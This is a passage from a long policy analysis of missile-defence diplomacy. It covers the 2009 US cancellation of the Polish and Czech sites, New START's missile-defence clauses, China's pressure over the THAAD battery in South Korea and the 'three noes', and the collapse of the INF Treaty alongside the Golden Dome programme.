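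Obama's remarks to reporters and the newspaper's account left it unclear which threat had to end. Obama spoke about nuclear weapons, while the newspaper mentioned long-range missiles. In a speech in Prague on 5 April, Obama said that if "the Iranian threat" were eliminated, the main reason for building missile defences in Europe would disappear. The difference between the nuclear and missile threats became important six years later.

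### The cancellation

On 17 September 2009 Obama cancelled the ten interceptors and the radar. He gave two reasons in *President Obama Speaks on Missile Defense in Europe* (White House, 2009). New intelligence assessments focused on Iran's short- and medium-range missiles, which could already reach parts of Europe, and American engineers had improved their smaller interceptors and sensors. He also called Russia's concerns about the old plan "entirely unfounded".

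Decent evidence suggests that these reasons were sincere. In 2009 the director of the Missile Defense Agency testified that its projections of long-range missiles from hostile states had been off by a factor of 10 to 20. Gates had recommended the original plan to Bush in 2006 and now recommended replacing it. Brookings' *A Better Base for Cutting Nuclear Weapons* (2009) points out that the Bush system would have been less effective against shorter-range missiles. But Washington could have added smaller interceptors without cancelling the larger ones, which it knew Moscow strongly disliked. The military case was probably strong enough to justify the decision by itself, and the expected benefit to relations with Russia probably made the decision easier.

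The new "phased adaptive approach" relied on the SM-3, an interceptor that the US Navy already fired from ships with the Aegis radar system. The United States would add faster versions over about a decade.

| Phase | Planned start | Interceptor and speed | Main location | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2011 | SM-3 IA, about 3 km/s | Ships in the Mediterranean, radar in Turkey | Fielded |
| 2 | 2015 | SM-3 IB, about 3 km/s | Deveselu, Romania | In service 2016 |
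| 3 | 2018 | SM-3 IIA, 4.5 km/s | Redzikowo, Poland | In service 2024 |
| 4 | 2020, later 2022 | SM-3 IIB, 5.5 km/s | Redzikowo, Poland | Cancelled 2013 |

The first two phases put a radar in Turkey and interceptors at sea and in southeastern Europe, which looked rather like Putin's offer of 2007. Medvedev called the decision "a responsible move", and the Iskander threat lapsed. The later phases revived the plan to put interceptors at Redzikowo, and Russia objected to those phases once it had studied the details.

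The announcement came on the 70th anniversary of the Soviet invasion of Poland. Some Polish tabloids wrote of "betrayal", and Lech Walesa, the former president, criticised American policy. John McCain, Obama's Republican opponent in 2008, told the Senate that the decision called American commitments to both countries into question, according to the Congressional Record. But the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, said the change should not affect Poland's security, and the Czech president, Václav Klaus, said he was certain that it did not mean cooler relations.

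Washington had not broken a treaty in force, because neither the Polish nor the Czech parliament had finished ratifying its agreement. Radek Sikorski, the Polish foreign minister, had also noted in 2008 that the Polish agreement could be cancelled if there was no money for it. But leaders in both countries had defended an unpopular project for years and gained nothing from it.

### Missile defence in New START

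Obama and Medvedev signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010. The treaty's preamble acknowledges a link between strategic offensive and defensive weapons that becomes more important as offensive weapons are cut, and adds that current defences do not undermine either side's offensive forces. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *New START treaty signed* (2010) translates this clause from the Russian text. The clause let Russia put the principle on record without requiring the United States to give up any of its existing defences.

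New START's only actual restriction on missile defence is in Article V, which forbids either side to put interceptors into launchers built for intercontinental or submarine-launched missiles, or to put such missiles into interceptor launchers. It exempts silos converted before the treaty was signed, namely five in California. The United States gave up very little by agreeing to this. The head of its missile defence agency told Congress that converting more silos would have been a setback to his programme. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains that the rule also helped the United States by keeping its missile defence sites closed to Russian inspectors, who might otherwise have needed to check them for conversions.

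Each government also issued a statement the day before the signing. Russia said in the *Statement of the Russian Federation Concerning Missile Defense* (U.S. State Department, 2010) that the treaty could be "effective and viable" only if American defences did not grow in number or quality. It said a build-up that threatened its nuclear forces would therefore count as one of the extraordinary events that allowed withdrawal. The United States replied that its defences were not intended to affect the strategic balance with Russia, and that it would continue to improve and deploy them (U.S. Department of Defense, 2010).

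Moscow's 1991 threat to leave START had a fairly clear test, which was whether the ABM Treaty survived. That treaty was gone by 2010, so the threat Russia made that year had no fixed trigger. Russia could decide when American defences had become too strong, but the United States had no way of knowing how many interceptors Russia would accept. Russia never withdrew on this ground before New START expired in 2026.

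Senate Republicans nevertheless feared that the preamble would restrain American defences. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Preamble and Missile Defense, Again* (2010), American military leaders saw no meaningful constraint in it. On 18 December 2010 Obama wrote to Senate leaders that he would do everything he could to deploy all four phases in Europe, although changes in technology or the threat might alter the details. The Senate approved the treaty four days later, in a resolution that rejected any limits on missile defence.

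Obama had now promised Russia that American defences would not threaten it, and promised the Senate that he would build the phase that worried Russia most.

### The demand for a legal guarantee

At a NATO meeting in Lisbon in November 2010, Medvedev proposed dividing Europe into two sectors, with Russia defending one and NATO the other. NATO refused because its members were bound to defend each other and did not want to depend on Russia for that defence. Moscow then asked for a legally binding promise that the missile defence system would not be aimed at Russian missiles.

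In his speech of 23 November 2011, reproduced in the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Statement on the situation with NATO countries' missile defense system in Europe*, Medvedev asked for more than verbal assurances. He wanted "specific military-technical criteria" by which Russia could judge American actions. Sankaran, in *Missile Defense Against Iran Without Threatening Russia*, found only one public explanation of these criteria, by Russian experts. They said the criteria would require the United States to change its radar software, keep Aegis ships away from the flight paths of Russian missiles and admit Russian observers to the sites.

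This would have made the promise much easier to check, but it would also have constrained Washington much more. Ellen Tauscher, the American envoy on missile defence, answered that Aegis ships had many other missions and that the United States would not accept limits on where they went. It would offer only a political assurance. The Senate would almost certainly have rejected anything stronger.

In the same speech, Medvedev ordered his forces to put a new early-warning radar in Kaliningrad on alert, protect their nuclear weapons better, equip new missiles to penetrate defences, and prepare ways to disable the American system's data and guidance. He said that if these measures were not enough, Russia would deploy Iskanders in Kaliningrad after all, and that it might also stop further arms control or leave New START.

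OSW's *Russia threatening to respond to US missile shield Europe* (2011) describes Medvedev's speech as a sign of Russian helplessness. Sokov (2011), in *Medvedev's Statement on Missile Defense Might Postpone Russia Dialogue Until 2013*, thought Moscow was mostly withdrawing from serious talks until after the American election. Both readings seem right, since Medvedev was about to leave office and most of the measures were improvements that a nuclear power would want to make anyway. Washington replied that it would not change its plans.

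On 26 March 2012, at a summit in Seoul, a microphone picked up a private exchange between Obama and Medvedev. Obama asked for time on missile defence and said, "After my election I have more flexibility." Medvedev promised to tell Putin, who was about to return as president. Republicans took this as evidence that Obama was planning a concession he would not admit to voters. In a Washington speech dated the same day, Tauscher explained why the United States refused to accept limits on missile defence.

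Re-election could give Obama flexibility only over his own programme, which he could slow down or cut without a treaty. It would not have given him a Senate willing to ratify a guarantee.

### The fourth phase

By then the number of planned interceptors was no longer trivial. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Technical Basis for Russian Concern over NATO Missile Defense* (2011) counts about 440 planned SM-3 interceptors, on 43 ships and at the two land sites. In the earlier example, 400 interceptors reduced Russia's 200 surviving warheads to 50. Most of the 440 would have been too slow or too far away to reach a Russian intercontinental missile, but the federation judged that the faster versions could in theory.

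Sankaran calculated that if the fastest interceptor left Poland at the same moment a Russian missile took off, it could intercept missiles from five Russian bases but not those from at least nine others. With a delay of more than 45 seconds, no interception from Poland would be possible. A satellite needs about 30 seconds to detect a launch, and radars need longer to plot the missile's course. Sankaran therefore used a delay of 155 seconds, which assumed help from a radar in Norway.

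The site in Poland could not have threatened Russia's long-range missiles without much faster tracking. But the United States was also planning satellites that might provide it. With those satellites, ships in the North and Barents Seas carrying the same interceptor could have threatened Russian missiles.

On 15 March 2013 Chuck Hagel, the new defence secretary, cancelled the fourth phase. He said Congress had cut its funding, and the money would help pay for 14 more interceptors in Alaska to defend against North Korea. The interceptor planned for the fourth phase also had technical problems, because early designs used liquid fuel that was unsafe on ships. The planned satellites were cancelled too.

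Sankaran expected this to open the way for new arms talks. But Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said within days that it was not a concession to Russia and that all of Moscow's objections remained. Russia still wanted a legal guarantee. When Obama proposed in June to cut deployed strategic warheads by up to a third, Moscow showed little interest.

Ryabkov had clear reasons to offer nothing in return for the cancellation. The Americans had attributed it to money and North Korea, so he could say it was not a concession to Russia. They had also kept the right to revive the interceptor or design a better one. If Obama had presented the decision as an offer to Russia, he could have asked for something in return, but he would then have had to defend it to a Senate that he had promised all four phases. He had also denied making a concession when he cancelled the Bush sites in 2009,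 which made it hard to ask Russia for anything in return.

### The Iran deal and the launchers

In July 2015 Iran agreed to limits on its nuclear programme. Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, promptly reminded Washington of Obama's speech in Prague and argued that the missile defence system had lost its purpose. American officials answered that the deal did not cover Iran's ballistic missiles. NATO had already said that spring, when negotiators agreed on the outline of the deal, that the agreement did not change the need for missile defence.

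Lavrov had a fair point under the condition as Obama worded it in March 2009, since Iran had moved away from nuclear weapons. But Iran kept its missiles, so the threat remained under the official's stricter version. Putting the condition in writing would probably have exposed this disagreement in 2009, when the two sides might still have settled it.

When the Romanian site entered service in May 2016, Russia made a new complaint, that the United States was breaking the INF Treaty. The treaty banned ground-based launchers for cruise missiles such as the Tomahawk, and the land sites use a version of the Mark 41, a launcher that also fires Tomahawks from American ships. The United States replied that the land version lacked the software, control equipment and other hardware needed for Tomahawks and had never fired one. American officials were accusing Russia at the time of testing a banned cruise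 missile, which gave Russia a reason to press the complaint.

Satellites cannot show what is inside a closed launch tube or what software runs it. On 18 August 2019, about two weeks after the INF Treaty ended, the United States fired a ground-launched cruise missile from a Mark 41 launcher in California. The test supported Russia's claim that the basic launcher could fire cruise missiles from land, but it did not show that the launchers in Romania were equipped to do so. The Pentagon said they were not.

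Even if the United States had put Tomahawk missiles at the Polish and Romanian sites, the military effect would have been modest. Each site has 24 launch tubes, while one American submarine of the largest type can carry 154 Tomahawks. In January 2022 the United States offered to let Russia confirm that there were no Tomahawks at either site, if Romania and Poland agreed and Russia opened two of its own missile bases to inspection. The Spanish newspaper El País published the offer on 2 February. Russia invaded Ukraine three weeks later, and the inspections never took place.

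Construction problems delayed the Polish site by six years. NATO declared it ready in July 2024, and Polish and American officials formally opened it that November. A Russian spokeswoman said the site had long been on a list of priority targets. Russia had already put Iskander missiles in Kaliningrad, as a senior member of the Duma confirmed in 2018.

### What Washington gained and lost

The 2009 cancellation coincided with a period of unusual Russian cooperation, and supporters of Obama's policy give the cancellation some of the credit. The dates support this claim better for some results than for others.

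On 6 July 2009, Russia agreed to let American military flights cross its territory to Afghanistan. This was ten weeks before the United States cancelled the planned Polish and Czech sites, so the cancellation does not explain the agreement. Russia may have expected a change in the missile plan, but it also wanted the Americans to contain the Taliban. It closed its transit routes to NATO in 2015.

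The evidence that the cancellation won Russian help on Iran is mixed. A few days after it, Medvedev said that sanctions were sometimes inevitable, and in June 2010 Russia voted for the toughest United Nations sanctions on Iran yet. That September it banned delivery of the advanced air defence missiles Iran had ordered. However, Russia had already voted for three weaker rounds of sanctions between 2006 and 2008, while denouncing the Bush plan. In late September 2009 Western governments also revealed a secret Iranian enrichment plant, which would have hardened Russia's position anyway. The cancellation may have helped with the tougher measures of 2010, but it is hard to credit it with more.

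New START is the best candidate for a concession gained by cancelling the Polish and Czech sites. In June 2009 a Russian official indicated that Moscow was unlikely to cut its arsenal while the sites went ahead. Medvedev said in 2011 that the cancellation "paved the way" to the treaty. He was complaining about the new American plan at the time, so it suited him to praise the earlier decision, but he had little reason to invent the connection. However, the two presidents had agreed on a range for the cuts in July 2009, before the cancellation, and Russia wanted a treaty because its own forces were shrinking with age. The cancellation probably made New START quicker and easier to finish, but it may not have been necessary.

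The United States also gave up less than it seemed to. The Czech government that signed the radar agreement had fallen in March 2009, and the opposition party leading the polls was against the radar. Even if the United States had kept the Bush plan, it might have lost the radar, which was the plan's main sensor. Similarly, Nixon traded away Safeguard sites that Congress would probably not have funded.

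The change of plan mainly damaged the allies' confidence. The Patriot battery promised to Poland arrived in 2010 on a training rotation, without live missiles. The Czech government left the new plan in 2011 because its proposed role, a small early-warning centre, looked like a consolation prize. Poland fared better, as it signed a revised agreement in 2010 and eventually got 24 launch tubes at the base where Bush had planned ten silos, though 11 years later than he had planned to finish them.

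## The THAAD missile defence battery in South Korea

When South Korea agreed in 2016 to host a single American missile defence battery, China put pressure on South Korean shops, travel companies and entertainers. Russia, by contrast, had answered the American sites in Europe mostly with military threats. China began to ease the pressure in October 2017, after the South Korean government said there were three things it did not intend to do. The two governments have argued ever since about whether those statements were promises.

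### Why Seoul accepted the battery

Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) is a mobile American system that shoots down short- to intermediate-range ballistic missiles late in their flight. A battery costs about $1 billion and typically has a radar and six launchers with eight interceptors each, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Moves Missile Defenses to Middle East*. THAAD intercepts missiles at altitudes of roughly 40 to 150 kilometres, above the reach of Patriot missiles.

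South Korea had avoided this kind of defence for years. In 1999 President Kim Dae-jung declined to join an American-led regional system, and Seoul later built its own separate system. When asked about THAAD, officials replied that there had been no request from Washington, no negotiations and no decision. Sankaran and Fearey (2017), in *Missile defense and strategic stability*, call this a policy of "strategic ambiguity", meant partly to avoid antagonising China, South Korea's largest trading partner.

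North Korea's weapons programme made the policy harder to keep. Kim Jong Un, who took power in 2011, had conducted about 50 missile tests and three nuclear tests by 2016. In a 2014 test, his forces fired a medium-range Nodong missile at a steep angle, so it flew about 650 kilometres instead of 1,500 and came down much faster. A missile on that path would be hard for Patriots to stop, and each Patriot battery protects only a small area. American commanders in Korea had been recommending THAAD since 2008.

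On 8 July 2016 the American and South Korean governments announced that they would deploy a THAAD battery in South Korea. The Pentagon said the system would be "focused solely" on North Korea, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. and South Korea agree to deploy THAAD antimissile system* (2016). One battery could not protect South Korea from a large attack, since it holds 48 interceptors and North Korea was thought to have 250 to 300 Nodong missiles, in addition to other types. Sankaran and Fearey expected the battery to blunt the opening salvo and give American and South Korean forces time to respond.

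### What the radar can see

China objected mainly to the battery's radar, the AN/TPY-2, which can work in two modes. In terminal mode it guides the battery's own interceptors. In forward-based mode it tracks missiles soon after launch and passes the data to other American defences, including the long-range interceptors in Alaska and California. The United States said the radar in Korea would use terminal mode. But both modes use the same hardware, and a crew can switch between them in eight hours or less.

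Published figures for the radar's range run from about 480 to 3,000 kilometres. *THAAD Radar Ranges* (2016), a post on the technical blog Mostly Missile Defense, shows that most of these figures are compatible because they are based on different targets and ways of using the radar.

| Range | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| About 480 km | A target the size of a baseball |
| 600 km | Terminal mode, with many warheads to track and new ones to search for |
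| 870 km | A warhead seen from the front, with 0.1 seconds of radar time per look |
| 1,500 to 1,730 km | A similar warhead, with up to 1 second per look |
| 1,800 to 2,000 km | Forward-based mode, according to the South Korean press |
| About 3,000 km | A missile whose engine is still burning, with no searching for other targets |

The strength of a radar echo falls with the fourth power of the target's distance, so doubling the range requires 16 times as much energy on the target, or a target that reflects 16 times as strongly. Keeping the beam on the target ten times as long increases the range by only 78%, and so does a target that reflects ten times as strongly. Together, these two changes increase the range from 870 kilometres to about 2,750.

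In *The Security Dilemma and THAAD Deployment in the ROK*, Li Bin (2016), a Chinese arms control specialist, argued that the lower figures wrongly assumed the radar would see warheads from the front. A warhead is a smooth cone that reflects very little from the front but more from its uneven back. According to Li, a radar in South Korea would see the backs of Chinese warheads flying over northeastern China. During Chinese test flights, it could collect data on how warheads differ from decoys. In a war, it could track missiles early in their flight toward the United States, which would give American interceptors more time and more attempts.

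If the United States fired two interceptors at once at each warhead, as in the earlier examples, its 44 interceptors would stop 16 or 17 warheads. If it had time to fire one, see whether it hit, and fire another only after a miss, they would stop 22. China had more reason than Russia to worry about losing another five or six warheads, because it had far fewer long-range missiles.

Sankaran and Fearey calculated that the radar was no threat to China's deterrent. They estimated its range against a warhead at about 800 kilometres on optimistic assumptions and about 600 on more realistic ones. All but one of the paths from known Chinese launch sites to the United States lie beyond that range, and China could avoid the exception by firing on a steeper path. They assumed the radar would be at Pyeongtaek, near Seoul. It was actually installed at Seongju, roughly 150 kilometres further southeast,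 which strengthens their conclusion.

The disagreement depends largely on how strongly the back of a Chinese warhead reflects radar. Sankaran and Fearey's range of 800 kilometres assumes a radar cross-section, the standard measure of reflection, of 0.01 square metres, and the highest value they tried was 0.025. Li gives no figure. A cross-section of 0.1 square metres would raise the range to about 1,400 kilometres, and 1 square metre would raise it to about 2,500. But telling warheads from decoys requires a clearer signal, which could shorten these ranges by a third. Li's argument therefore holds only if the back of the warhead is much easier for radar to detect than the front, which is plausible but impossible for outsiders to check.

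Switching the radar to forward-based mode would also leave the interceptors in South Korea largely useless, as ASPI's *The AN/TPY-2 radar and second-strike guarantees* (2017) points out. The United States already had radars in that mode in Japan, according to DOT&E's *Terminal High-Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) and AN/TPY-2 Radar (Forward-Based Mode)*, so it had less to gain from switching the one in Korea. However, the radars in Japan do not have the same view of Chinese warheads, and the United States could abandon a promise about the radar's mode if its policy changed.

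Li proposed that South Korea guide the THAAD interceptors with the Green Pine, a less powerful Israeli radar that it already owned. The swap would have addressed China's main complaint and been fairly easy to verify. The blogger guessed that the two systems could not work together as built, and saw little incentive for anyone to make them compatible.

China may not have wanted a technical solution. When the United States offered a briefing on the radar in early 2016, a Chinese spokesman replied that China did not see the matter "as simply a technical one". Sankaran and Fearey conclude that China was more worried about a stronger American alliance system on its border than about the radar itself.

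### Pressure that China said it was not applying

China could not do much to the United States over one battery, but it accounted for over 21% of South Korea's trade in 2014, so it put pressure on South Korea instead. CSIS's *China & South Korea End THAAD Dispute* lists retail, tourism, cosmetics and entertainment as the industries China targeted. Lotte, a South Korean conglomerate, had given up a golf course at Seongju for the battery, and in 2017 Chinese authorities closed dozens of its supermarkets in China, citing fire safety. Chinese travel agencies stopped selling group tours to South Korea. Korean singers could not get approval for concerts, and Korean dramas disappeared from Chinese television. Most contacts between the two countries' armed forces also stopped, according to South Korea's Ministry of National Defense's *2018 Defense White Paper* (2018).

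Tourism probably suffered the largest loss. A common estimate based on Korea Tourism Organization data is about $6.5 billion for the first nine months of 2017. It multiplies the fall in Chinese visitors from the year before, about 3.1 million, by the roughly $2,000 that the average Chinese visitor spent in 2016. This assumes the dispute caused the whole fall. The estimate also counts spending rather than profit, including money spent on imported goods in duty-free shops, and leaves out losses at Lotte's stores and the entertainment companies. South Korea's central bank estimated that the dispute reduced economic growth in 2017 by about 0.4 percentage points.

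China denied retaliating and said its people were acting on their own feelings, which made a legal challenge difficult. In March 2017 the vice foreign minister, Ahn Chong-ghee, told the South Korean parliament that the tour ban might break World Trade Organization rules if Seoul could show that the Chinese government was behind it, but that circumstantial evidence was not enough (The Korea Post's *THAAD is for self-defense solely aimed at N.K. missiles* (2017)).

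Deployment went ahead regardless, and the radar and two launchers were working by early May 2017, days before South Koreans elected Moon Jae-in president. Moon delayed the other four launchers for an environmental assessment, then reversed himself that summer after a North Korean long-range missile test. The Arms Control Association's *Moon Reverses THAAD Decision* reports that Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, called the reversal regrettable. Moon's government still described the deployment as temporary until the assessment was finished, which left it some room to negotiate with Beijing.

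### The three noes

On 30 October 2017 the South Korean foreign minister, Kang Kyung-wha, told parliament that Seoul was not considering any additional THAAD batteries, would not join an American regional missile defence, and would not turn its cooperation with the United States and Japan into a military alliance. These statements became known as the "three noes". A Chinese spokeswoman, Hua Chunying, welcomed them the same day and said she hoped Seoul would act on its pledges (Zhang, 2017, *Beijing hopes Seoul acts on THAAD pledge*).

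The next day each government published a statement on the results of talks between Nam Gwan-pyo, a South Korean security official, and Kong Xuanyou, a Chinese assistant foreign minister. The two sides agreed to return exchanges in all areas to normal. AFP's *South Korea, China seek to warm frosty ties* (2017) calls the statements "strikingly similar". In both, South Korea recognises China's concerns and says the battery is not directed at any third country, while China repeats its opposition and notes South Korea's position.

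Neither text contains the three noes. China lists three concerns, and South Korea responds by referring to positions it had already made public, which the texts do not spell out. Kang had stated those positions in parliament the day before. Her answers do not quite match China's concerns as reported in *Beijing, Seoul agree on military-to-military contacts on THAAD* (Zhang, 2017).

| Kang, 30 October | China's concern, 31 October | Could China see a change? |
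|---|---|---|
| No additional batteries being considered | Additional THAAD deployment | Yes, because a battery needs a site and a large radar |
| No joining an American regional missile defence | The building of American-led missile defence networks | Only partly, because shared data leaves little outward sign |
| No three-way military alliance | Military cooperation among the three | A treaty would be public, but closer cooperation could grow quietly |

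The third row is the most open to dispute, since Seoul could greatly expand military cooperation with Japan and the United States without calling it an alliance. In December 2023 the three countries began sharing warning data on North Korean missiles in real time, which also came close to breaching the second no, on joining the US missile defence system.

None of the three noes affected the radar at Seongju. If the radar was China's main worry, China settled for very little. Beijing may have accepted by then that the battery would stay, or it may have cared more about the alliance all along. The two governments agreed to discuss THAAD through military channels, but not to inspections of the battery. According to the blog post on radar ranges, China could tell from outside which mode the radar was using. That would have let China detect a change of mode but not prevent it.

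China's side of the exchange was just as vague. A South Korean presidential official said that because Beijing claimed never to have retaliated, any change in its policy would "take effect slowly" (The Korea Post). China could hardly promise in writing to lift measures it said did not exist, so Seoul had no promise to cite if it thought the pressure was easing too slowly.

### Promise or policy?

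Seoul has maintained that Kang was describing existing policy, and good evidence supports this. South Korea had refused to join American regional defences since 1999, and a three-way alliance would have been unpopular with voters because of Japan's colonial rule over Korea. Nam, who had negotiated the understanding, said in October 2020 that it was neither a promise nor an agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry answered that the two sides had reached an agreement, according to Jeong in *China Responds to THAAD 'Three No's Agreement' Denial*.

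The timing supports Beijing's view that Kang's statements were pledges. She made them one day before China agreed to restore normal relations, and Hua publicly called them pledges before the two texts came out. Seoul could have corrected Hua then, but it might have lost the settlement by doing so.

Both accounts can be true, because Kang could describe existing policy accurately and still expect China to give something in return for the statement. The dispute is over whether Seoul could later change the policy without breaking its word. China had some reason to want more than a description, because Seoul's earlier formula of no request, no negotiations and no decision had also been a description, and it stopped applying once Seoul decided to accept THAAD.

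Yoon Suk-yeol, a conservative who had campaigned on bringing in more THAAD batteries, became president in May 2022. That August his foreign minister told Wang Yi that the three noes were neither an official pledge nor an agreement, according to Daum's *Beijing wags finger at Seoul on Thaad, Three Nos*. The Chinese foreign ministry then said Seoul had announced "three noes and one limit", with the limit applying to how the battery at Seongju operated. Yoon's office replied that THAAD was a matter of self-defence and not open to negotiation.

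The 2017 texts set no such limit. The nearest provision is South Korea's assurance that the battery served its original purpose and did not harm China's security interests. Beijing could read that assurance as ruling out forward-based mode. Because the two governments had no agreed list of commitments, Seoul could not prove that China had added a new commitment.

Yoon's government finished the environmental assessment in 2023, which ended the battery's provisional status, but it never brought in a second battery. Chinese pressure may have discouraged the government. The United States also has only a few batteries worldwide, so it may have had none to spare.

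### Interceptors leave for the Middle East

In 2025 the United States sent Patriot batteries from South Korea to the Middle East for several months. It began drawing on the THAAD battery in March 2026, during its war with Iran. Security cameras recorded six launchers leaving Seongju on the night of 3 March, according to Portal Obronny's *USA przenoszą pociski THAAD?* (2026). They went to Osan Air Base, south of Seoul, where crews unloaded the interceptors.

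President Lee Jae-myung, who took office in June 2025, told his cabinet on 10 March that Seoul had objected but "cannot fully enforce our position" (The Dong-Ilbo's *U.S. moves THAAD missiles from South Korea to Mideast* (2026)). A 2006 understanding lets Washington move its forces in Korea to other regions. In April the American commander, General Xavier Brunson, told the Senate that the THAAD system remained in South Korea, while munitions were "waiting to move". All six launchers were back at Seongju by 21 June, according to The Korea Times' *All 6 THAAD launchers return to Seongju from Osan* (2026). The United States has since stationed a new short-range air defence system at Osan, the first deployment of that system at an overseas US base (오 (2026), *美 '아이언돔' IFPC, 해외 美기지 첫 배치… 오산에 둥지 틀었다*).

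China gained little when the United States removed the interceptors, because it had objected mainly to the radar. The United States removed them because it needed the missiles elsewhere, not as a concession.

Lee's admission also suggests that Seoul could not have guaranteed the "one limit". Seoul was able to keep all three noes because it could decide for itself whether to provide land for another battery, connect its own defences to an American network or sign an alliance. But the battery at Seongju belongs to the United States. If Seoul could not stop its ally from removing the interceptors, it probably could not have controlled how American soldiers ran the radar. China would have needed a promise about the radar from Washington, which took no part in the 2017 understanding.

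## Golden Dome, the end of New START and new missiles in Europe

The last two treaties that limited US and Russian nuclear missiles have ended. The INF Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, ended in August 2019, and New START's limits on long-range weapons expired in February 2026. A year before New START expired, President Donald Trump ordered a missile defence, later named Golden Dome, whose stated targets include Russian and Chinese missiles. Russia, the United States and several European governments have talked about new limits but have not agreed on any.

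### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

The United States first publicly accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty in 2014, and in late 2017 it named the weapon, a ground-launched cruise missile called the 9M729. A year later Dan Coats, the American director of national intelligence, explained how Russia had supposedly got around the rules. The treaty let a country test a missile meant for ships or aircraft at any range from a fixed launcher on land. It also allowed mobile launchers for ground-based missiles that flew less than 500 kilometres. Coats said Russia had tested the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and below 500 from a mobile one. By his account, each test looked legal by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range.

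Russia said the missile's range was 480 kilometres. In January 2019 its officers showed foreign military attachés a launch canister and said that a heavier warhead had slightly shortened the range. The United States did not attend, arguing that a display on the ground could not show how far the missile flew. That was correct, because range depends on fuel and engine performance, which nobody can judge from a closed canister. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so neither government had a right to inspect further.

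The United States gave notice in February 2019 that it would withdraw, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Trump had also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles, so the treaty might have ended even if Russia had scrapped the 9M729.

Later evidence favours the American charge. In October 2025 Ukrainian officials told Reuters that Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine 23 times since August, and that one of the missiles had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. Ukraine has an interest in making this claim, but it also has the missile wreckage as evidence.

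### A moratorium with a vague condition

As the treaty ended, Putin declared a moratorium under which Russia would not deploy intermediate-range missiles in Europe or any other region unless American ones appeared there first. NATO governments rejected this because, by their count, Russia had already fielded several battalions of the 9M729, and they thought a freeze would leave Russia with such missiles and NATO with none. Russia still called the 9M729 legal, so it saw itself as offering restraint and getting nothing in return.

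In October 2020 Putin offered to keep the 9M729 out of European Russia if NATO showed similar restraint, and he proposed mutual checks. Russia would inspect the American Aegis Ashore missile defence bases in Romania and Poland for cruise missiles, and the other side would confirm that there were no 9M729s in Kaliningrad.

Inspectors can easily confirm that a missile is absent on the day they visit, but trucks could bring the 9M729 back the following week. Kaliningrad is also a tiny part of European Russia, and a missile that flies 1,200 kilometres can reach Warsaw from the Moscow region. NATO dismissed Moscow's offer, which would have let American inspectors into some Russian missile bases. Fifteen months later, shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine, Washington offered to let Russia carry out checks at Aegis Ashore, but Moscow was not interested.

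On 4 August 2025 the Russian Foreign Ministry said that the conditions for the moratorium had disappeared. It pointed to American launchers sent to Denmark, the Philippines and Australia for exercises, and to a plan to deploy missiles in Germany. The American and German governments had announced in July 2024 that temporary deployments of Tomahawk cruise missiles, SM-6 missiles and a hypersonic weapon still in development would begin there in 2026, ahead of a permanent deployment. Russia had fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024, more than eight months before it ended the moratorium.

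Putin had never said whether bringing in a launcher for an exercise, or firing a missile from a Russian test range, counted as a deployment. Each government could therefore argue that the other had deployed first.

In December 2025 Russia and Belarus announced that the Oreshnik missile had gone on duty in Belarus. The military effect is probably small, since the missile can already reach nearly all of Europe from Russia. Deployment in Belarus shortens the warning time a little and makes Belarus a target. Unlike NATO in 1979, Washington and Berlin had not offered to give up their planned missiles in negotiations.

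Some European governments now seem willing to negotiate. Meduza's *Europe ready to discuss conflict-prevention mechanisms with Russia* (2026) reports that in November 2026 diplomats told the Financial Times they were ready to discuss limits on deploying certain missiles and the Open Skies Treaty, which had allowed observation flights over each other's military sites. They were responding defensively to the Trump administration, which a week earlier had mentioned new "frameworks" for European security agreed with Moscow. This alarmed European governments, which insisted on taking part and on settling the war in Ukraine first, according to UNN's *Europe is ready to discuss with Russia the revival of Cold War-era* (2026).

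European governments have more to bargain with than they did in 2007, when Poland and the Czech Republic waited for Washington to decide. They can refuse to host American missiles, and several are developing their own ground-launched missiles. But a limit on where missiles can be deployed would need inspections, because trucks can move these missiles.

### What Golden Dome is for

Trump signed the order, titled *The Iron Dome for America*, on 27 January 2025, a week into his second term. According to the order, the United States had defended its territory only against "rogue" states and accidental launches since leaving the ABM Treaty. The new system was instead to protect the country against ballistic, cruise and hypersonic missiles from any adversary, including "peer" ones. The plan included satellites to track missiles, interceptors in space, more interceptors to hit missiles near the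 end of their flight, and ways of destroying missiles before launch.

American officials told Moscow for almost two decades that their missile defences were limited and not directed at Russia, though Russia doubted those assurances. With the 2025 order, the United States dropped both claims, so Russian planners now know that it wants a defence against them.

The order's strongest argument is that a defence could deter small attacks. An enemy might fire a handful of nuclear missiles at American bases or a single city to frighten Washington into backing down, betting that the president would not answer with a full-scale strike. If a defence can stop a handful, the enemy has to fire many more to be sure of hitting anything, and a large attack makes massive retaliation much more likely. This works even if Russia could overwhelm the defence with its whole arsenal. The order also says the system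 should secure America's ability to retaliate. Defending missile silos for that purpose threatens a rival less than defending cities, and the Nixon administration first presented Safeguard as a defence of silos.

Trump has claimed much more than this. In May 2025 he said the system would have a success rate very close to 100%.

Lamb and Grego answer that there is no prospect of an effective defence against long-range missiles in the foreseeable future, and that an ineffective one would still be dangerous. Russia and China will react to what the system might become, and a budget in the hundreds of billions of dollars gives them reason to expect a lot. They can add warheads to existing missiles, build gliders that evade interceptors, or attack the satellites. Lamb and Grego also object to interceptors that hit missiles just after launch, because the defender would have so little time to decide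 that crises would become more automated and more prone to mistakes.

### Why interceptors in orbit are so expensive

Space-based interceptors account for most of the dispute and most of the cost. A missile is easiest to hit while its engines are burning, because it is bright and has not yet released its warheads or decoys. But the burn lasts only three to five minutes, and an interceptor in low orbit circles the Earth every hour and a half, so at any moment nearly all of the interceptors are too far away to reach the missile in time.

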